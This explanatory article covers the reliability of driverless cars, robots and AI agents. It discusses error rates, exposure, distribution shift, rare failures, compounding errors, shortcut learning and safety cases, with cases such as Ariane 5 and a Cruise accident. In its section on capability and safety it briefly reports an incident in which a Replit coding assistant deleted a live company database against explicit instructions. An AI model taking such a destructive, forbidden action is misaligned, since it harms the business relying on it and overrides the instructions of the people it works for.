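# Reliability of autonomous systems in unfamiliar environments: distribution shift, rare failures and compounding errors

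## Reliability, error rates and unfamiliar conditions: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes a series of decisions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis and many warehouse robots are autonomous systems. So are AI agents, which are programs built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) that do work by reading files, running code and calling other software. The reliability of an autonomous system is the degree to which it keeps doing its job correctly over a stated amount of use and in stated conditions.

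Engineers often summarise a system's reliability as an error rate. A system with a low error rate per use can still fail badly when its surroundings change, when it meets a dangerous situation that no test included, or when one job requires thousands of correct decisions in a row.

### What an error rate measures

An error rate is the number of errors divided by exposure, the amount of use that the count covers. For a taxi, exposure is usually miles, while for an agent it may be hours of work, jobs, or calls to other software. An error count without its exposure can mislead. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, re-examined reports from four companies that tested driverless cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The reports list 479 disengagements, which are exits from autonomous mode, most of which were nothing like crashes. The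 companies rank in a different order by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile.

An error rate is also an average over one particular mix of situations. In an invented example, a taxi misjudges one in 10,000 working traffic signals and one in 100 signals that have lost power. On an ordinary day, one signal in 1,000 is dark, and the taxi makes about 1.1 errors per 10,000 signals. If a power cut darkens a third of the city's signals, the taxi makes about 34 errors per 10,000 with the same software, some thirty times as many.

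A reliability claim should state the conditions it covers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a driving system's record on certain roads, in certain weather and traffic, applies to those conditions, and that any wider conclusion needs further evidence. An error rate of one per 10,000 signals is incomplete without the city, the season and whether the power was on.

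### The shared terms

A driverless taxi and an agent that edits documents can serve as standing examples.

| Term | Meaning | Driverless taxi | Document-editing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | One decision or action of the system | Braking for a cyclist | Moving one entry in a ledger |
| Task | A series of steps that together succeed or fail | Taking a passenger across town | Reorganising a year's accounts |
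| Run | One attempt at a task | Tuesday's 9 a.m. ride | One attempt at the reorganisation |
| Exposure | The amount of use that a count covers | Miles driven | Tasks attempted or hours worked |
| Error | A wrong step or a wrong internal state | Mistaking a plastic bag for an animal | Putting a payment in the wrong category |
| Failure | A harmful or unsuccessful outcome | An injury, or a stranded passenger | Accounts with a wrong total |

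The distinction between error and failure matters most in practice. A taxi that mistakes a bag for an animal may slow down slightly and still deliver its passenger on time. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out definitions that engineers still use and stressed that many errors never affect the system's external behaviour and so never cause a failure. An error rate can therefore overstate the harm, though it can also understate it when one unnoticed error makes every later step wrong.

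Organisations can define "fault" and "error" differently, so two safety reports can agree about an incident and still seem to contradict each other. It helps to check how each document uses the words. Avižienis and colleagues call the cause of an error a "fault", so the order runs from fault to error to failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which a fault is the form an error takes in the software, so the order runs from error to fault to failure.

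### Why a good test score may not travel

Engineers can't write a rule for every situation that a taxi or an agent will meet, so they collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. A system could do well on those examples by memorising them, so engineers set some aside before training, called the held-out test set, and test the system on them afterwards.

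A held-out test set is a good check against memorising but a poor check on whether the data resemble the conditions of use, because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. If every X-ray in the collection came from one hospital, both sets share that hospital's machines, patients and record-keeping, and a system that relies on those peculiarities will score well on the test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes 2018 work on pneumonia-detection software in which performance varied between hospitals and there was evidence that the models could exploit hospital-specific information.

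A salmon-counting project gives an unusually clean measurement of the gap between performance in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Fisheries managers place sonar sensors in rivers and count the passing fish, mostly by having experts watch the video. Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026), who describe the project in *CFC26*, had helped build software to do the counting. Models that did well on the group's earlier test collection did worse when installed at real sites, and the drop was larger at sites that differed more from the river in the training data. The group therefore built a new collection from eleven sites and trained models on it in two ways. In one version, the training data included footage of the river under test, recorded before the test footage. In the other, the training data included no footage of that river.

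When the training data included the Mad River in California, the count there was off by 33 fish for every 100 that passed, compared with 80 when the river was left out. A developer who had tested only under familiar conditions would have reported the lower error rate.

Results differed at other rivers in the same experiment. At two sites on the Kenai River in Alaska, the error stayed below about 7 per 100 in every version. At the Eel River in California, it was 80 per 100 even with local footage in the training data, probably because the fish there are small and far from the sensor. A model may do badly in a new place because the place is unfamiliar or because it is difficult, and only comparing results with and without local training footage can separate these causes. Van Horn and colleagues trained each model once and give no margins of error, so the size of the gap at any one river is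 approximate.

Public rankings of agents have the same problem. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that an average score on a familiar test set does not directly predict how well an agent will handle requests in actual use. It cites a comparison of six sets of test tasks in which correlations between the rankings on two sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.85, where 1 would mean the same order on both sets and 0 would mean no relation. The top agent on one list may therefore be only average at the work a buyer needs done.

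### Three problems behind the same figure

Two taxi fleets and an agent could all have a reported error rate of one per 10,000 steps and still be unfit for release, each for a different reason.

Distribution shift is a difference between training and use, either in how often situations occur or in what the right response to them is. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day. The software was already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before crossing, but the number of dark signals was new. The requests arrived together, a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. A car could have handled a single dark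 signal perfectly in a test without revealing this problem, which arose because many cars needed help at once.

A harmful situation may also be too uncommon for anyone to have tested it. A rare failure is one so infrequent that a test of ordinary size will probably not show it. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck the person before stopping. Its software then classified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging the person forward. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that this flaw could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's fleet had driven about 5 million driverless miles by late October 2023, according to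 GM Authority's *Cruise Traveled 2 Million Driverless Miles In California In 2023* (2024). An identical fleet driving the same distance would more likely than not have had no such collision, and its record would have looked better even though it was no safer. Even knowing what to look for, Cruise needed about three weeks of searching old driving data and running simulations to make its estimate.

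Finally, a task that needs more steps to go right is more likely to fail, which is called compounding. In the simplest case, the success rates of the steps multiply. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured a similar effect with real documents from 52 kinds of work. They had a model make an edit and then reverse it, for example by splitting a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models of spring 2026 had damaged an average of 25% of the content.

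Developers have since replaced those models with stronger ones, so the 25% applies only to the models of that time. The same experiment also found that two models that were almost level after two edits were far apart after twenty, and this result is likely to hold for longer. The short test overestimated how well the models would do on long work and failed to show which model was better at it.

More testing of the same kind would help with some of these problems more than others. Driving more miles on ordinary days would slowly make it more likely that testers see a rare failure, but they would learn little about how the system handles a citywide power cut. Running a thousand more two-edit tests would not show how it handles longer sequences of edits.

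### Capability, reliability and safety

A system is capable if it can do a task at all, reliable if it does the task every time, and safe if its failures don't cause serious harm. In engineering, Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as "continuity of correct service" and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings.

Running an agent on the same task several times distinguishes capability from reliability. If a tester runs each task five times, the share of tasks solved at least once measures capability, and the share solved all five times measures reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models this way on two sets of tasks, one covering general research and file handling and the other airline customer service. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under identical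 conditions.

Their measure of consistency gives an agent a score of (2*p* − 1)² on each task, where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds, and averages these scores across tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. The first solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 on every run and never solves the other 20, so it scores 1 on every task and 1 overall. The second solves each of the 100 tasks in 80% of its runs, so it scores (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. Although their average success rates are the same, a user of the first agent can learn which tasks not to give it. A high consistency score doesn't mean that an agent performs well, because an agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1.

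Across models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in their overall reliability score. They designed the score to study how agents fail, so a higher success rate does not automatically raise it. Someone deciding whether to release an agent also cares how often it fails, and newer models have improved a good deal in that respect. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan accept in principle the objection that a high enough success rate would make the other measures irrelevant. For unsupervised work with high stakes, they put that threshold somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, though this is their judgement and is not based on measurement.

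Safety needs to be measured separately because an average treats all failures alike. Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which a coding assistant from the firm Replit deleted a live company database against explicit instructions. A table of success rates would count that failure the same as a badly formatted date. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have an excellent average.

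A system can also be safe but unreliable. A taxi that parks whenever its software is unsure strands its passengers but may harm nobody. Whether stopping is safe depends on where and when the car stops, and in the San Francisco power cut the waiting cars added to the problems. How much unreliability people can accept also depends on who checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

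### The questions to answer before release

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only when it comes with a definition of failure, the operating conditions, and evidence. They also hold that the evidence no longer applies once the system or its conditions change materially. Someone judging a particular system can turn these requirements into a series of questions, starting with what the system is for and what would count as failure, because a test result has no clear meaning until those are settled.

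1. Where, by whom and for what will people use the system, and which uses are out of bounds?
2. Which outcomes count as failures, how bad is each, and how many per mile, hour or task would be tolerable?
3. How do the conditions of use differ from the conditions that supplied the training and test data, and where would those differences cause more errors?
4. How many steps does a task take, and what failure rate for the whole task follows from the error rate of a step?
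5. Does one error make the next more likely, and how often does the system notice an error and undo it in time?
6. How much exposure do the tests cover, and how high could the true failure rate be without contradicting their results?
7. How did the system do in places, with tools or among users that were absent from its training?
8. Which rare failures could do serious harm, who has gone looking for them, and how often would they occur?
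9. How small can the first release be, what would reveal unfamiliar inputs or a rising error rate, and what would limit the damage in the meantime?
10. Does the evidence support release in all of the intended conditions or only in some, and which later changes would make it out of date?

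## Stating the conditions of use and the tolerable failure rate

To define a good result before anyone tests a system, someone has to write down the conditions of use, which outcomes count as failures, how severe each kind of failure is, the unit of exposure, and the tolerable failure rate for each severity. A team that sets these rates after seeing the test results will be tempted to pick ones the system already meets.

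### The operational design domain

Makers of driverless vehicles use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the conditions in which they designed a system to work. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is the current standard for describing an ODD. It divides the conditions into scenery (road types, junctions, roadworks), environment (weather, smoke and dust, light, data connection) and moving elements, such as other road users. Each boundary has to be objective, for example "rain below 5 millimetres an hour" rather than "light rain".

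The data connection is a condition of use that is easy to forget. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes an incident in which a group of driverless taxis came to a standstill, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile network.

A similar list for the document-editing agent would cover file formats and sizes, languages and currencies, the number of edits in a job, the software the agent may call, who gives the instructions, and whether anyone checks the result.

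An ODD lists the conditions a system is designed to handle, but the place where people use the system may present others. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that happens there, so the vehicle needs a safe fallback for when it leaves its ODD. Koopman and Widen point out that older safety practice often relied on a person to keep the system within its limits, such as a pilot who stays on the ground in a storm. Without a person, the system must not start outside its limits and must respond acceptably when conditions change suddenly. The ODD also needs updating because, according to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024), it belongs to one specific system and changes with every alteration to that system's sensors or design. For an agent, a new model or tool would be such an alteration.

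### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, flew normally for about 37 seconds, then swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One part of it aligned the unit's instruments before launch. This part had no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an old Ariane 4 requirement to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It converted a number that depended on horizontal velocity to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal velocities early in its flight than Ariane 4 did, so the number became too large. The unit's processor shut down, as the specification required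 for any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

Engineers had foreseen this type of error and found seven variables at risk, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor and because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight-path data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit on it. A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem.

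More successful Ariane 4 flights would have added no evidence about how the inertial reference unit would behave at Ariane 5's higher velocities. The unit's specification did not state its operating limits, so nobody could compare them with Ariane 5's flight path and notice the mismatch. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board thought stating these limits should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

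Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer may in some cases rely on the service history of similar equipment on another aircraft, but should identify the differences between the two and explain why the history still applies. A buyer can ask a vendor to do the same when the vendor cites an agent's record with other customers.

### Known and unknown hazards

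The Ariane units had no broken parts and worked as specified, but their specification did not cover the situation they were in. For road vehicles, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards of this type. It addresses incomplete specifications and the technical limits of sensors and software, while other standards cover component faults and cyberattacks. The 2022 edition is current, although ISO has registered a project to replace it.

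SOTIF sorts scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. A scenario can move between groups. Before Cruise's October 2023 accident, striking a person and then pulling over was an unknown hazardous scenario for the company. The accident made it a known hazardous scenario, and an effective software change would make it known and safe. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes the overall aim as reducing the number of hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown.

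Developers can test known hazardous scenarios one by one, but they can't list the unknown ones. They therefore explore real roads, run long fleet trials, and then have to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard's procedure and separates two figures that people often confuse. The acceptance criterion is the tolerable level of risk, for example one needless emergency stop per 400,000 miles. The validation target is the test result that would show the system meets it. Switching from road tests to simulation changes the validation target but should not change the acceptance criterion.

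### Severity classes

Aviation has the most developed scheme for matching tolerable failure rates to severity. The table lists the FAA's four classes of failure that affect safety, with invented counterparts for the document-editing agent. The rates apply only to aircraft.

| Severity | Effect on an aircraft | Tolerable rate per flight hour | Invented counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | A badly formatted date |
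| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | A wrong total that the client's accountant catches |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | A large payment to the wrong supplier |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Permanent deletion of a company's records |

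Each step up in severity lowers the tolerable rate a hundredfold. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic one, however improbable that single failure seems. For the agent, this would mean that one wrong command could never destroy the records, for instance because there is a backup the agent has no permission to access.

The classes are useful only if the list of failures is broad enough. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which driverless taxis interfered with its work. Often the taxi had stopped because it could not continue safely. A developer who counted only collisions would miss many of these incidents, although they delayed emergency crews. Someone also has to decide how severe it is to strand a passenger and, for an agent, whether abandoning a job halfway is better or worse than finishing it wrongly.

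### Exposure and scale

A tolerable failure rate has to be stated per hour, per task or per some other unit, and the best choice is one whose count rises with the number of chances to fail. Flight hours suit an engine, which can fail at any time during a flight. Tasks usually suit an agent better than hours, because a faster agent does more work in each hour and so has more chances to do harm.

The unit also lets readers calculate how many failures a rate will produce. If an agent fails harmfully in one task in a million and people give it 1,000 tasks a day, it will fail about once every three years. At 100 million tasks a day, the same software will fail 100 times a day. Hardly anyone will notice if those failures are badly formatted dates, but the product can't stay on sale if they are deleted databases. To allow at most one deleted database a month at that scale, the developer would need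 a failure rate of one in 3 billion tasks.

An individual user's risk does not change with scale. Someone who gives the agent ten tasks a day would still wait about 270 years, on average, for a one-in-a-million failure. The benefits also grow with scale, but total harm matters to those who have to deal with it, such as a fire department or a regulator, and it matters more when many failures happen on the same day. Any target failure rate should therefore come with the largest scale at which it applies, and the developer should recalculate the target before expanding.

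### Choosing the tolerable rate

The best-known absolute rate is aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA traces it to British regulators working on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They estimated the existing rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.

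A fixed rate is known to developers in advance, is the same for every manufacturer, and does not loosen because the alternative is bad. But it depends on the industry that produced it. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million flight hours, so a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of ever occurring. An agent that performs 100 million tasks a day passes that exposure on its first day, and at one failure in a billion tasks it would fail every ten days on average. The FAA also warns that the figures are not accident-rate goals and apply only to hazards that statistics can describe, alongside fail-safe design and engineering judgement. A developer whose system fails mostly through misjudgement therefore gains very little by adopting the number without the rest of the method.

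Units also differ between industries. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) quotes thresholds of one in a billion per flight hour for aircraft and one in 10,000 per item for robots that handle objects. Ranking these by strictness requires knowing how serious a failure is in each case.

Regulators of driverless cars have mostly chosen a human benchmark. The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, from June 2026, require them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). Betschinske and colleagues show how simple the calculation can be with an example from ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that the car brakes needlessly and is hit from behind. The example sets the tolerable rate of needless braking at the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end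 collisions. In a hypothetical country with 1.5 million such collisions over 600 billion miles driven each year, that is one per 400,000 miles, and a safety factor of two makes it one per 800,000. This limit is strict because most needless braking causes no collision, but lenient because the system won't prevent every collision that humans cause.

A human benchmark is easy to explain and uses data that governments already collect, but those data often describe the wrong drivers or conditions. Crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so "competent" is a stricter standard than the average, and the statistics don't measure it directly. They also cover all roads and all weather. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges how hard it is to find human data that match a particular ODD, and any comparison of Waymo's taxis with human drivers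 has to solve this problem. For many of the jobs that agents do, nobody has measured how often people fail.

Some also object in principle to judging a car by its total risk. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, note that earlier UN and EU rules compare the "overall level of risk" with that of a careful driver. A car could meet that standard by preventing many motorway deaths while causing a few new ones among pedestrians. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that posing less total risk than human drivers is not enough, because that comparison leaves out negligence and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

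One way to set a tolerable failure rate is to compare what happens if the system is released with what happens if it is not. The Waymo document cites a 2017 study in which RAND, a US research organisation, argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars could lead to hundreds of thousands of avoidable deaths over many years. For an agent that handles invoices, the comparison may be financial. If it saves $2 on each invoice and a misdirected payment costs $10,000 to put right, it breaks even at one such payment in 5,000 invoices.

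This method counts the harm of delay, which a fixed rate leaves out, but its result depends heavily on forecasts and on what people would otherwise do. Koopman and Widen observe that driverless taxis as safe as human drivers could still increase deaths if they drew passengers away from public transport, which is much safer than driving. A total also doesn't show who pays. If the vendor keeps the $2 and the customer bears the $10,000, the vendor can profit at a failure rate that ruins its customers.

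For most releases, a combination of methods is easier to defend than any one alone. A human benchmark or a cost calculation can set the tolerable rate of ordinary failures, while a fixed cap applies to irreversible ones regardless of savings elsewhere. If the system can't meet the cap, or if showing that it does would take an impractical amount of testing, the developer can narrow the conditions of use. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), redefining the product in this way usually reduces risk more than any other measure.

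### The safety case

A safety case collects these decisions and the evidence for them in one document. The main standard for driverless vehicles is UL 4600, whose third edition is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment.

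UL 4600 prescribes the topics the argument must address but sets no threshold for passing. Koopman and Widen explain that the developer defines "safe" and then has to show that the system meets that definition, so a reader should look at the definition before the evidence. The standard counts injuries to people and damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, whereas carmakers have tended to judge each hazard separately. If 50 hazards each occur once in 10 million hours, together they produce one event every 200,000 hours on average.

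### How this step goes wrong

Developers often describe the conditions of use too broadly. "City streets" includes streets with wet concrete or fallen power lines, and Koopman and Widen record driverless taxis getting stuck in wet concrete and dragging fallen power lines along the road. "Business documents" is also too broad a description for an agent. Developers can test a description by giving it to two engineers, along with a set of unusual situations, and seeing whether they agree on which situations it covers.

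An average can also hide a group for whom the system is much more dangerous. Of the fire department's 74 incidents, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district of San Francisco with an unusually high number of emergency calls. Nobody can tell whether the taxis did worse per mile there without knowing how many miles they drove in the area, but residents bore a large share of the risk either way. An average can hide dangerous types of situation too, as with the dark traffic signals. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined a driving system under sensor noise and found that a single noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six types of scenario. It also notes that two disturbances can push a car off its path by the same average distance while one of them causes severe errors far more often. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for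 AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the usual remedy of dividing the overall criterion into separate targets for each class of scenario.

A failure rate can also look misleadingly low when it is averaged over use in which failure is unlikely or impossible. Suppose that an aircraft's landing system fails catastrophically in 5 of every billion landings. Averaged over ten-hour flights, that is 0.5 failures per billion hours, which is within the limit. The FAA does not allow this averaging for a failure that can occur only in one phase of flight. It has the manufacturer treat the risk per flight as if the flight lasted one hour, which gives 5 failures per billion hours and exceeds the limit. Similarly, including motorway miles can make a taxi look safer than it is if its collisions happen at junctions. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in every 1,000 deletions, and only one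 step in 500 is a deletion, reporting errors per step makes it look 500 times safer than reporting them per deletion.

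## Why systems make more errors outside their training conditions

A system's error rate can rise in new conditions for two reasons. Difficult situations may become more common, even if the system handles each kind of situation as well as before. Or the system may do worse in a kind of situation it used to handle well, because a pattern in the training data no longer holds. The first effect is simple to calculate from the system's error rate in each kind of situation and how often each kind now occurs. The second is much harder to predict, because it depends on which patterns the system learned in training.

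### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let *x* be an input, such as a camera image or an invoice, and *y* the correct response to it. *P* is the probability of an event in the training data, and *Q* is the probability of the same event when the system is in use.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct response to each input stays the same:

*Q*(*x*) ≠ *P*(*x*), while *Q*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y* | *x*).

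If a self-driving taxi company collects its training data in Phoenix and then opens in Boston, its cars' cameras will record far more snow, but the cars should still brake for pedestrians.

In label shift, the correct responses become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each response look the same as before:

*Q*(*y*) ≠ *P*(*y*), while *Q*(*x* | *y*) = *P*(*x* | *y*).

Suppose an agent checks invoices for fraud. Half of fraudulent invoices list a new bank account, compared with 1% of honest ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, an invoice with a new account has about a 5% chance of being fraudulent. If a wave of fraud raises the rate to one in 20, that chance rises to about 72%. An agent that keeps approving invoices with new accounts will then make many more errors, even though honest and fraudulent invoices each look the same as before.

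In concept shift, the correct response to the same input changes:

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *P*(*y* | *x*).

In San Francisco, a driver may usually turn right at a red light after stopping. In New York City this is illegal unless a sign allows it, so a car trained only in San Francisco could make the turn smoothly and break the law. Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on what the system can observe. If the input includes the city's name and the training data cover both cities, the correct response to each full input has not changed, so this is not concept shift.

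Real changes often combine all three. A system can also cause its own shift, for example when a small error leaves a robot's arm in a position that no training example covered.

### When only the mix changes

Suppose a system makes errors in 0.1% of common situations and 20% of rare ones. If a share *r* of all situations is rare, the overall error rate is

(1 − *r*) × 0.1% + *r* × 20%.

Suppose a system makes errors in 0.1% of the situations that were common in its training and 20% of those that were rare. If the rare situations make up 0.1% of what it encounters, its overall error rate is about 0.12%. If they make up 10%, the same system has an error rate of about 2.1%, roughly 17 times as high.

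The mix of common and rare situations can also decide which of two systems makes fewer errors. Call the system above A, and suppose system B makes errors in 0.3% of common situations and 5% of rare ones. With 0.1% rare situations, A has an error rate of 0.12% and B has 0.30%. With 10% rare situations, A has 2.1% and B has 0.77%. Their error rates are equal when about 1.3% of situations are rare. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that answer questions about images. Its test collections vary the share of questions with a misleading cue, such as a false sentence pasted onto a photograph, from none to half. Each model's error changes linearly with that share, so the ranking of any two models can reverse at most once.

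A team that knows the error rate in each kind of situation can calculate the overall rate for a new mix of situations without a new test. But the rate for rare situations is hard to measure. A test of 10,000 cases from ordinary conditions would include about ten rare ones, and system A has an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

The formula also assumes that the error rates within common and rare situations stay constant, but they often rise. Sometimes they rise because the system has to extrapolate, and its training data provide little information about inputs outside their range. *SSA* (2025) reports on small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to infer a straight-line function from a few examples. They did well on functions like those in training, but their errors rose sharply as the functions became steeper. Errors can also rise on inputs that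 look ordinary.

### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a system relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe an example from 2019. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and software trained on the photographs relied heavily on the ink. In use, the software would examine skin that no doctor had yet marked. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) summarises other early work, which found that image-recognition networks often relied on local texture, whereas people recognise objects mainly by shape.

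A network can learn to rely on any cue that reduces its errors on the training examples. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), shortcut cues tend to predict the answer less well than the intended features but are more "available", roughly meaning that a network learns them more easily.

In 2026, robot models could still fail by relying on a cue that predicted the right action only in training. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several such models in simulation on two tasks that involved bowls in different places. Each task always had its own camera position, so a model could tell from the view which bowl to pick up without using the instruction. The researchers then swapped the camera positions.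 π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 66% of trials with the familiar pairings and in none with the swapped ones. In every swapped trial, it went for the bowl that had been paired with that camera position in training.

The same effect appeared on a physical robot that had to place a cup on the left or right as instructed. When the cup's colour and a towel in the background both indicated the task, the SmolVLA-V1 model succeeded in every trial with the familiar cues and in none with the cues swapped. When colour was the only cue, it succeeded in 57.5% of the swapped trials. The experiments are deliberately extreme, since few real datasets contain a cue that matches the task every time.

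Large collections of robot recordings can accidentally contain strong cues. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, which combines more than a million recordings from separately collected sets. Each set has its own rooms, cameras and tasks, with little overlap, so the setting can indicate the task. Three models trained on this collection picked up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel.

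Xing and colleagues calculate how much the camera view reveals about the task, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). For two equally large sets that share no views or tasks, the value is 4/(*C* + 4), where *C* measures the variety within the sets in bits. With one view and one task in each set, *C* is 0 and the value is 1. With four equally common views and four equally common tasks in each, *C* is 8 and the value falls to a third. If the sets share some views and tasks, the value can fall further.

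Xing and colleagues tested this with π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on a real robot arm with two cameras. After training in which each camera was paired with only one object, π0 succeeded in 20% of trials with the pairings swapped. Adding recordings of a third object from both cameras raised this to 75% and removed the shortcut. But variety alone is not enough. When they increased the number of camera views from two to ten and gave each task its own view, another model's success rate under swapped conditions fell to zero. A buyer can therefore learn more by asking which things always occurred together in the training data than by asking how much data there was.

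The choice of model also matters. Gerigk and colleagues found that SmolVLA, which is much smaller than π0.5, never followed the misleading camera view, although it completed only 10% of the swapped trials. When they replaced its vision and language component with the one that had the best general benchmark scores, the new model often followed that view, so those scores were a poor guide to this weakness.

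Agents built on language models can learn shortcuts for choosing tools. During training, *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) added a meaningless tag to factual questions for which web search was useful. When the tag was then added to maths problems that needed no search, the paper's measure of unneeded searches rose by 19.9 points on one set of problems and 39.2 on another. A similar tag on maths problems during training hardly changed how often the agent ran code on factual questions. The agent had improved steadily on the factual questions during training but little on the maths, which may explain the difference.

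Shortcuts can also inflate a test score before any shift occurs. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six leading models of the time, including GPT-5, on medical questions with images. Models sometimes chose the right answer when the image was missing and the answer options were in a different order. Anyone can repeat this kind of test on newer models by removing an input that should be essential and checking whether the score falls.

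### Underspecification

In the ink-mark example, the training data favoured the wrong cue. In other cases, several cues fit the training data equally well, and chance decides which one a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test set but may behave differently elsewhere.

One example is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the data show a growth rate of 0.2. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits exactly, and so does a rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. In the standard equations, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. More early data of the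 same kind would not show which forecast is right.

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem, underspecification, in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting values and other chance elements of training. On the usual test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Underspecification accounts for this wider spread, but not for the loss of accuracy that all the copies share. A copy's accuracy on the usual images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

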